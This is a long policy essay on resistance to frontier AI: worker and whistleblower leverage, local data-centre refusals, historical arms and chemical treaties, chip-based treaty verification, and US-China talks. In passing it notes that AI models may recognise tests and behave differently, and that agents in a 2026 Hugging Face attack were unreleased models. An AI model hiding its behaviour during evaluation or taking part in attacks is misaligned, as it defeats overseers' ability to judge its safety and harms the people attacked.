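Pi and colleagues studied 43 disputes in which people made specific demands of those who build, use or oversee AI. They looked for cases in a database of AI incidents, two earlier academic studies and the news, and narrowed 87 candidates to 43. One researcher coded each case for who complained, how the other side responded and what happened, and a second checked the coding.

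Companies and public bodies tended to resist in six ways. They denied responsibility, as Air Canada did when it argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. They denied or played down the harm, limited who could challenge them and where, and defended the technology as the best option. They also used trade secrets or non-disclosure agreements to hide information, and made small concessions while delaying larger ones.

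Unions, professional bodies or employee groups took part in 14 of the disputes. Pi and colleagues coded the disputed system or project as ended in seven of those 14, compared with nine of the other 29. This is weak evidence that workers have more leverage than other critics, because the researchers chose well-documented, varied cases rather than a random sample, so campaigns that failed quietly are probably missing.

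Pi and colleagues found that an organisation's own costs and alternatives could matter at least as much as publicity. They attribute the failure of the Nimbus protests and the 2023 open letter calling for a pause partly to the feared harms not having fully happened yet. The demands also threatened core interests. This threat seems to matter more, judging by Maven, whose critics also feared future harms but were asking Google to give up only a small part of its business. A demand to stop frontier development would threaten most of what OpenAI or Anthropic does.

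Concessions also need to be enforced. Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace a disputed formula for disability benefits, but in 2025 a court found the responsible department in contempt for failing to carry out the agreement. Google's employees had no court order to enforce the company's weapons pledge.

### Employees of frontier developers

The clearest demonstration of employee power at a frontier developer came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, and most of the board left.

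OpenAI could not have replaced nearly all its staff, so their threat to leave was credible. But they used it to restore a chief executive whom the board had removed, and the board's legal duty was to OpenAI's mission rather than to its investors. Many employees also owned shares they would soon be able to sell at a high price. Employees with that much money at stake may be reluctant to make the same threat to stop a profitable release.

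In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to let staff report dangers anonymously to boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish those who went public when other channels failed. A month earlier, after press reports about it, OpenAI had dropped a policy under which departing employees who refused to promise never to criticise the company risked losing shares they had already earned.

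Whistleblowers put pressure on a company by disclosing information rather than by withholding their labour. The company can hire another engineer, but it cannot easily take back information that a regulator has received. California's SB 53 forbids large frontier developers from punishing safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, and it requires these developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. However, these protections mainly cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, and they apply to reports made to officials and managers, not to journalists.

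In September 2026 several insiders spoke publicly under their own names. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* quotes Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic, as saying "neither company is acting responsibly". Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that AI might kill everyone and that "we need to slow down", but did not resign.

One resignation rarely delays a company much, and it leaves the company with one fewer worried employee. A joint refusal to work would delay it far more, but each employee would have to trust that colleagues would join. A pledge that took effect only once enough colleagues had signed would reduce the risk of acting alone. Employees who stopped work over a danger to the public might still lose their jobs, because American labour law mainly protects strikes over pay and working conditions.

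### The Hollywood strikes

American film and television writers went on strike in May 2023, and actors joined them in July. Studios could not replace thousands of writers and actors at once, so most scripted production stopped. The writers settled in September and the actors in November.

Under the writers' contract, studios may not credit AI as an author or force writers to use it, and they must tell writers when material they are given is AI-generated. The actors won rules on consent and pay for digital replicas. These terms are enforceable, which makes them stronger than most promises AI companies have made. But they limit how studios use AI, not what developers may build. The writers' contract also left open whether studios could train AI on old scripts.

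Actors still control access to their faces and voices. Pi and colleagues report that in December 2025 the British actors' union Equity began balloting its members over digital scanning. If one actor refuses to be scanned, a studio can hire another, but it needs somebody's consent to make a replica, so a refusal by most actors would be hard to get around.

### The October walkout

Irreplaceable, a group launched in August 2026, tried to organise workers and students across the United States. Its founders include climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions. On 20 October it held a National Walkout to Freeze AI to demand a halt to rapid AI development while the public and Congress set rules.

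KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports rallies across 50 cities and college campuses, with about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reports dozens of students at one New York campus. There is no reliable national count. If the typical site drew 25 to 100 people, the total would be 1,250 to 5,000, but two sites are a poor basis for an estimate.

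Despite its name, the event was closer to a protest than a strike, because students who leave a lecture don't deprive OpenAI of anything. National Nurses United, one of Irreplaceable's partners, represents nurses whom hospitals would struggle to replace, but a strike would hurt hospitals and patients long before it hurt an AI developer. Nurses have more direct leverage over whether their own hospitals use AI.

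### How one town refused a data centre

Towns can refuse permission for data centres even if they have no other influence over AI companies. Pi and colleagues describe a case in Peculiar, Missouri, where Diode Ventures proposed a $1.5 billion data centre. The company required non-disclosure agreements, so elected officials could not share details of the project with their constituents.

Residents learned of the plan in early 2024 and organised against it. A woman in Chesterton, Indiana, who had successfully opposed a similar project, gave them her campaign materials. In October the Board of Aldermen, the town's elected council, voted to remove data centres from the uses that its zoning rules permit. The vote effectively ended the project and made it harder for other developers to propose one.

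The opponents needed only a majority on a small council. They did not have to persuade anyone outside the town or agree on whether AI was dangerous.

### How many projects opponents have stopped

Three groups track these disputes, and their totals differ widely. Data Center Watch, a research project run by an AI security company, counts projects that opponents have blocked or delayed. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) reports its figures for the first quarter of 2026, and *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (TechSpot, 2026) reports those for the second.

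The other two sources count only cancellations. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports third-quarter figures from Relae, a climate company. *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (Heatmap News, 2026) gives a much higher value for the same quarter.

| Tracker | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
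| Data Center Watch | April to June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July to September | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap | July to September | Cancelled | Not given | About $130 billion |

Heatmap thinks even its own total is too low, since only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. The trackers do agree that opposition often succeeds and that cancellations are rising. Heatmap finds that about half of the projects that met local opposition this year were canceled. Relae's 16 cancellations are up from seven in the same quarter of 2025, according to *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026). Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 and stopped four more through zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five.

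By August, more than 500 towns and counties had blocked or restricted data centres, according to *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join in* (Stan, 2026). *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) notes that some now act before any developer has proposed a project.

On 14 July, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium, when Governor Hochul ordered a one-year pause on new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts. Data Center Watch (2026), in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, adds that legislators in 14 states had introduced restrictions, and that Maine's legislature had approved a moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it. Industry advocates fear that New York's moratorium will embolden Democrats elsewhere, according to Long and Webb (2026), in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*. But Aton (2026), in *Coming to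 a county near you*, found governors and state legislators hesitant to follow New York's example.

New York legislators want to go further than the state's data center moratorium. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that a bill with stricter rules was on its way to Governor Hochul in early December.

### Do these refusals slow frontier AI?

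The cancelled projects are a small share of what developers plan to build. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* counts about $3 trillion of American projects due to start construction between 2026 and 2030. The $260 billion that Heatmap counted in 2026 is just under 9% of that.

If AI computing power would otherwise double every year and none of the cancelled projects moved elsewhere, losing 9% of that power would set the industry back by about seven weeks. Opponents would have to prevent half of the planned computing power to delay the industry by a year. The effect could grow, though. At the third quarter's pace, opponents would stop more than $500 billion of projects a year.

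The real delay so far is probably shorter than seven weeks. Developers often look at several sites for one data centre, so some of the cancelled projects might never have gone ahead. Others will move, since a project that one town refuses can bring tax revenue to the next, but there is little evidence on how many do. Towns therefore have a collective-action problem of their own, because a town that protects itself by refusing a project can't limit how many are built elsewhere. A state moratorium makes moving harder, and a national one would leave only foreign sites.

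A developer short of computing power can also reduce service to customers before it cuts back on training. Local refusals might therefore make AI more expensive for the public without much slowing the development of the most capable models.

Communities are more likely to win better local terms than to hold back AI. The policies that accompany New York's moratorium would make large data centres contribute to grid upgrades, and the state is reconsidering their tax incentives. Those changes would address many residents' complaints, but they would also remove a reason to oppose the next data centre.

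### Could job losses lead to a ban?

Workers might have more influence if AI threatened most of their jobs at once. Sterri and Skjelbred argue that rapid automation could create enough political pressure for an international ban on frontier AI research, whereas AI accidents may not. Companies can dismiss an accident as a glitch, but mass unemployment is harder to explain away. Unions already have members and organisers, and small businesses threatened by automation might join them. If workers in many countries faced the same shock, they could press their governments to sign and enforce a ban, which would incidentally protect everyone from the existential risk posed by AI.

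The argument depends on AI replacing workers quickly. If it replaced them gradually, Sterri and Skjelbred expect that some would find new jobs, governments would calm the rest with small concessions, and many would blame themselves for failing to learn new skills. The focus groups in which Americans called retraining their own responsibility suggest that this self-blame is realistic.

Sterri and Skjelbred conclude that people who want a ban might have to support faster automation for a while and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as labour protections or a universal basic income. They admit that this is ethically dubious, but argue that it is less objectionable than allowing accidents because society generally lets companies replace workers with machines. Mass unemployment could also increase the danger by giving more skilled people a motive to misuse AI, helping authoritarian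 politicians or raising the risk of war.

That reply does not justify the strategy. A company that automates a job usually hopes to make something more cheaply, and the public may benefit. The strategy would make workers' losses worse so that they became angry enough to be useful.

Another objection is that the backlash might come too late, because a model can become dangerous before companies have used it to replace many workers. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that developers need revenue from each generation of products to pay for the next, so they expect automation to come first. Events in 2026 weaken this answer. The agents behind the Hugging Face attack were unreleased models, and many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their strongest models can be released safely. Investors paid for those models long before most workers felt their effects.

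Automation also weakens strikes. In the earlier example, a company that could replace three-quarters of the strikers' work had no reason to settle. Workers therefore have the most bargaining power before AI can do their jobs, when fewer of them are angry enough to strike. AI researchers face the same problem, since AI already writes most of the code at the major developers.

In a democracy, people who lose their jobs can still vote, so they could still put pressure on the government even if strikes decline. China would also have to join an international ban, and independent trade unions are illegal there. The Chinese government might slow automation if it feared unrest, but it could do so without stopping research.

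Governments elsewhere could make the same choice, because they can protect jobs without banning frontier research. A union might accept job guarantees or a share of the profits, much as Hollywood's writers accepted limits on how studios use AI. Sterri and Skjelbred themselves warn that a ban on deployment alone would leave investors free to fund more powerful systems while they waited for the ban to end. Workers might instead demand a ban so broad that it also stopped research on making AI safe.

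People who want to prevent a catastrophe could still work with unions on demands that serve both groups, such as protection for whistleblowers or a limit on how fast companies may automate their own research. Such an alliance would need trust. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that some AI safety advocates could hasten automation while others organised the workers it harmed, but concede that the plan might fail if it became public. Unions would have good reason to leave once they learned that their allies had helped put union members out of work.

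## How earlier technologies were restrained, and what an AI treaty would need

A worldwide ban on frontier AI research would have to bind countries that distrust each other. Other technologies have been restrained before, though none of these cases is a close match. One treaty has nearly eliminated the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, another ended most nuclear tests in the open air, and biologists once paused their own genetic engineering experiments until they had safety rules.

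### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays, and some manufacturers changed propellants before the United States banned most such sprays in 1978. But world demand for CFCs in refrigeration, foams and electronics kept growing. DuPont, the largest producer, scaled back its search for substitutes around 1980, when the threat of further regulation faded.

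The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and later revisions turned this into a complete phase-out. Members report their production and trade every year. They may not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join, and a fund helps poorer members pay for the change.

Historians disagree about why the treaty succeeded. In *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, credits diplomacy and scientific cooperation. In *There's Money in the Air* (1997), James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue that DuPont backed regulation because it expected to profit from more expensive substitutes. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson gives much of the credit to expert panels that kept finding ways to cut ozone-depleting chemicals faster. The expected profit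 helps explain why DuPont accepted a treaty, but that profit depended on governments being ready to impose one, since few customers would otherwise have paid extra for the substitutes.

The treaty was also a bargain for the United States. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites official estimates that it would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits. The benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion even if no other country had acted, so the US was not in a prisoner's dilemma.

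Cheating still happened. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and other researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Measurements of the air had revealed the violation, but only after about six years. Emissions then fell again.

### Nuclear tests and the freeze

In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of them. Scientists began to warn about fallout in food. In 1957, weapons designers told President Eisenhower that with more tests they could build bombs almost free of fallout. Campaigners wanted the tests to stop. The chemist Linus Pauling gathered thousands of scientists' signatures, and in 1961 tens of thousands of American women joined a one-day strike for peace.

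In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Each country could detect the banned tests from outside its rivals' borders, so the treaty needed no inspectors. It ended most fallout, but the three powers moved their tests underground, and the arms race continued. France and China did not sign and went on testing in the atmosphere for years.

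Lawrence Wittner's *Resisting the Bomb* (1997) gives the protest movement much of the credit for the test ban treaty. Marc Trachtenberg's *A Constructed Peace* (1999) describes the treaty as part of a wider settlement between the great powers that aimed partly to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons. Public pressure better explains why leaders wanted to end fallout than why they reached a deal in 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis.

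In 1980 the researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Up to a million people marched for this "freeze" in New York in 1982, and it won nearly every state referendum held on it that year. Neither government adopted it, but in 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. Wittner again credits the movement, while Paul Lettow (2005), in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons*, stresses the president's own hatred of the weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985, which had little to do with American marchers, also mattered.

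### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared the experiments could accidentally create dangerous microbes. About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. Riskier experiments required better-sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

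The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. They bound only researchers who took federal money, and local committees checked compliance. When the physician Martin Cline broke the guidelines in 1980 by treating patients abroad with recombinant DNA, he lost federal grants. Public pressure had an effect mainly at the local level, as when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some experiments at Harvard and MIT until a panel of residents had reviewed them. Congress considered several bills but passed none. The institutes relaxed the guidelines as evidence of safety accumulated.

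Berg later described Asilomar as a success that won public trust. In *Molecular Politics*, Susan Wright (1994) argues that the scientists kept control by defining the problem narrowly, as one of laboratory accidents, and leaving out biological weapons. The concern about weapons proved justified. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which provided for no routine inspections, then secretly expanded its weapons programme and used genetic engineering in it.

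### How AI compares

| | CFCs | Nuclear tests in the air | Recombinant DNA | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to agree | A few large producers and many governments | Three nuclear powers at first | Scientists and their funders | A few leading developers, mostly in two countries, and many followers |
| Commercial value | Modest | None directly | Small in 1975 | Enormous |
| Can outsiders see violations? | Yes, after some years | Usually within days | Seldom | They can see large data centres but not what runs in them |
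| Substitute | Other chemicals | Underground tests | Weakened bacteria and sealed laboratories | Existing or specialised models, for some uses |
| From first alarm to rules | 13 years | 9 years | Under 3 years | No treaty more than three years after the 2023 open letter |

Every successful limit let people keep doing most of what they wanted. An AI treaty could do the same for customers, who could keep using today's models, but would do less for developers, whose investors are paying for the next ones. AI researchers would also have to pause during a boom, whereas biologists paused before their field had much of an industry. Genentech, the first major company to use recombinant DNA, started 14 months after Asilomar.

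Frontier AI is easier to restrain than CFCs in one respect, because the most capable models come from very few companies. But others catch up quickly, so a treaty among the leaders would work only temporarily unless it also covered the chips that the others need.

### Setting a limit

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a group of countries in capping the size of training runs and banning research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. People could keep using current, safe AI.

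A limit on training is easiest to state as a number of computing operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American state laws, would take 100,000 of these chips about 29 days and draw more than 100 megawatts. With 1,000 chips, it would take about eight years. A large violation therefore needs a large building, a lot of electricity and a supply of chips, all of which outsiders might notice.

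The advantage shrinks as training methods improve. If Ball's estimate of a fivefold yearly gain in efficiency applied fully to training, then two years from now 1,000 hidden chips could match today's training run of 10²⁶ operations in about four months. The treaty would have to lower the limit every year and slow research into better methods. That research is far harder to detect, because a small team can do much of it with little equipment.

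*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, an essay by a signatory of the Statement on Superintelligence, a 2025 appeal for a ban, proposes a cruder limit, a cap on the gigawatts of new data centres that the United States and China may each build. Satellites could check compliance without anyone inspecting a computer. But the cap would not cover existing sites, and a one-gigawatt site with about 700,000 H100s could finish a 10²⁶-FLOP training run in four days. The cap would therefore slow the growth of the largest runs but not prevent dangerous ones.

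A third kind of limit applies to the pace of self-improvement. In December Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new model to help build its successor, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026). Checking this would require people inside the company, since satellites could not detect a violation. Amodei cites the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks as a precedent.

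### Members and inspectors

An AI treaty would need the United States and China because they have the leading developers. Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips, and the Netherlands, home to the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, would matter almost as much. The treaty could take effect before every country joined. The Montreal Protocol could take effect once at least 11 countries had ratified it, provided they accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. An AI treaty could set a similar threshold for members' share of the world's computing power and, like the Montreal Protocol, forbid members to supply countries that had not joined.

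Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check what declared chips are doing. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the training run, including its data and code. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, then repeat short stretches of the training to confirm that the recorded data and code produce a model with those fingerprints.

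Inspectors could keep costs down by checking a random sample of chips. If a country secretly used 1% of its declared chips for a banned run, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. But the calculation fails if chips are missing from the declaration or someone has tampered with their records. Inspectors would also have to track chips from the factory onwards and account for the millions already sold.

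Such inspections would require deep access to some of the world's most closely guarded companies. Governments would worry that inspectors might steal model weights or learn how to train better models. The test ban avoided this problem because its signatories could monitor each other from a distance. The 1987 missile treaty is closer to what an AI treaty would need, since bitter rivals agreed to admit inspectors, but the United States withdrew from it in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

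### Breaches and endings

A penalty is useful only if it comes before the violator benefits from cheating. The CFC violation took years to expose, but the delay did little harm because the ozone layer changes slowly. A developer with 100,000 chips could finish a banned training run in a month. Inspectors would therefore need continuous access, and treaty members would have to agree on penalties in advance. For example, a late declaration might lead to more inspections, and a hidden training run might lead to a cut-off of chip supplies.

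Harsher threats are less believable. Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The threat might work against a small state, but carrying it out against a nuclear power could cause the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent.

An AI treaty would also need rules for changing its limits and for withdrawing. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority can tighten limits on chemicals already covered, and the new limits bind every member without further ratification. The test ban lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. AI can change a lot in three months, so a treaty with a short notice period would be little more than a temporary pause, but a very long notice period might keep countries from joining.

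Deciding when to lift a pause would be harder still. Scher and colleagues would halt dangerous work until AI can advance without the risk of catastrophe, but somebody has to judge when that is. If lifting the pause requires a unanimous vote, one country could make it permanent. If each country decides for itself, the pause will last only as long as the least cautious one wants. Asilomar avoided this problem because biologists could run experiments to find out how dangerous their microbes were. Tests of AI models are less reassuring because the models may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

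### The conditional pause

Many people who would never stop alone say they would stop if everyone else did. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and it asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge. Players in an assurance game need common knowledge to cooperate.

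AsiaOne reports that on 6 December Amodei opposed an American pause unless China joined, put the chances of that at "very low", and added, "but we should try". A conditional promise requires nothing of its maker until the condition is met, so this could be said by someone who sincerely wants a pause or by someone who expects never to have to stop.

A promise to stop only if every other developer stops is hard to trigger. If ten developers would each join with a probability of 90%, independently of one another, all ten would join only 35% of the time. A promise to stop once developers with, say, 90% of the world's computing power have stopped would be much easier to trigger, but it could let a holdout catch up. The promise also has to specify who confirms that the others have stopped and how soon everyone may restart if one of them has not.

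From late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union observed a conditional pause in nuclear testing while they negotiated, without a treaty or inspections. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing after preparing in secret, and the United States followed within weeks. More nuclear tests took place in 1962 than in any other year. An AI pause without inspections could break down in the same way, with each side stockpiling chips and ideas to use when it ends.

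Countries also have to agree to stay in their current positions relative to one another. Reagan rejected the nuclear freeze partly on the ground that it would lock in a Soviet advantage. An AI pause would preserve the American lead, which gives China a reason to refuse. But a country that expects to fall further behind might prefer a pause.

### Appeals and talks

Public appeals have become more ambitious. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025 with the backing of more than 200 prominent people, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for. A month later, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, who range from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to the Trump ally Steve Bannon, want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public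 buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The breadth of support is impressive, but the statement does not specify exactly which development would be banned or who would enforce the ban.

Official summits had been moving the other way. At the Paris AI summit of February 2025, organisations that wanted to discuss security threats had to do so in nearby hotels, and delegates heard that existential risk could be dismissed as science fiction, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* from RUSI, a British defence think tank.

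The United States and China began serious talks on AI in September 2026, when they announced a dialogue and an incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the White House calling the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calling it AI. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Before the November round in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue would cover sharing methods for testing AI, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

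Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the new agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Nothing announced so far limits the training of more capable models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

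Chip controls complicate the talks. In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in overseas data centres. Amodei's September essay had asked for such controls along with a slowdown, and China's government called the plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Controls give Washington something to trade for Chinese restraint, but they also push China to make its own chips, which outsiders would find harder to count. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy because it is building its own industry, though he thinks it is many years behind.

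Amodei thinks a looser outcome is more realistic than a joint pause. Democracies would slow their own companies and constrain China through export controls, and the Chinese government would hold back development because it saw AI as a threat to its rule. This would require no inspectors, but it relies on a guess about how China's leaders see their interests.

### The case against trying

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Anton Leicht argued in March 2025 that the main powers have little reason to want an AI treaty, and that advocates are wrong to treat the issue as a coordination problem that a clever enough treaty could solve. If Americans wanted to restrain AI, they could regulate their own companies, which build most frontier models. Americans would be suspicious of any effort led by China. Middle powers such as Germany or India have little leverage, and a treaty they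 proposed might look like a trick to help them catch up.

Leicht also doubts that diplomats can keep up. Governments disagree about how important AI is, and each will change its mind several times during a long negotiation. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law about product safety. When AI became politically important, senior politicians reopened compromises that officials had reached, and the act nearly failed. The same could happen repeatedly during a treaty negotiation that lasts several years.

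Leicht therefore expects narrow deals after something has gone wrong. The naval powers agreed to limit their battleships in 1922, once Britain could no longer afford the race and America had little need of more ships. In 2015 China and Russia joined Western governments in a deal to restrict Iran's nuclear programme. Experts should prepare short proposals that leaders could adopt separately during a crisis, and help more governments understand AI beforehand. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper from the London institute Chatham House, likewise concludes that rapid progress may become possible only through a crisis.

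The historical record partly supports Leicht. The test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis, but governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established that CFCs caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. The protocol was a cheap fix to a problem they all shared, and neither the US nor the Chinese government currently sees a halt to AI that way.

Some of Leicht's premises have weakened since 2025. The United States now wants something from China on AI, since Bessent complains of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The heads of the leading American companies have asked for a slower pace, and the two governments are talking. But Huamani and Chan list competition, profit and Trump's opposition as obstacles to any coordinated slowdown in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The Hugging Face incident has so far led to a channel for reporting incidents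 rather than a limit.

The main weakness of waiting for a crisis is that the first one might be too large to recover from. Even after a smaller one, leaders could sign an agreement overnight, but building tamper-resistant chips and finding millions of unregistered chips would take much longer. Leicht's advice to have proposals ready should therefore extend to hardware, trained inspectors and a register of chips. *Pacing the Frontier* recommends much the same preparation, which a government could begin without deciding whether it will ever want a pause.
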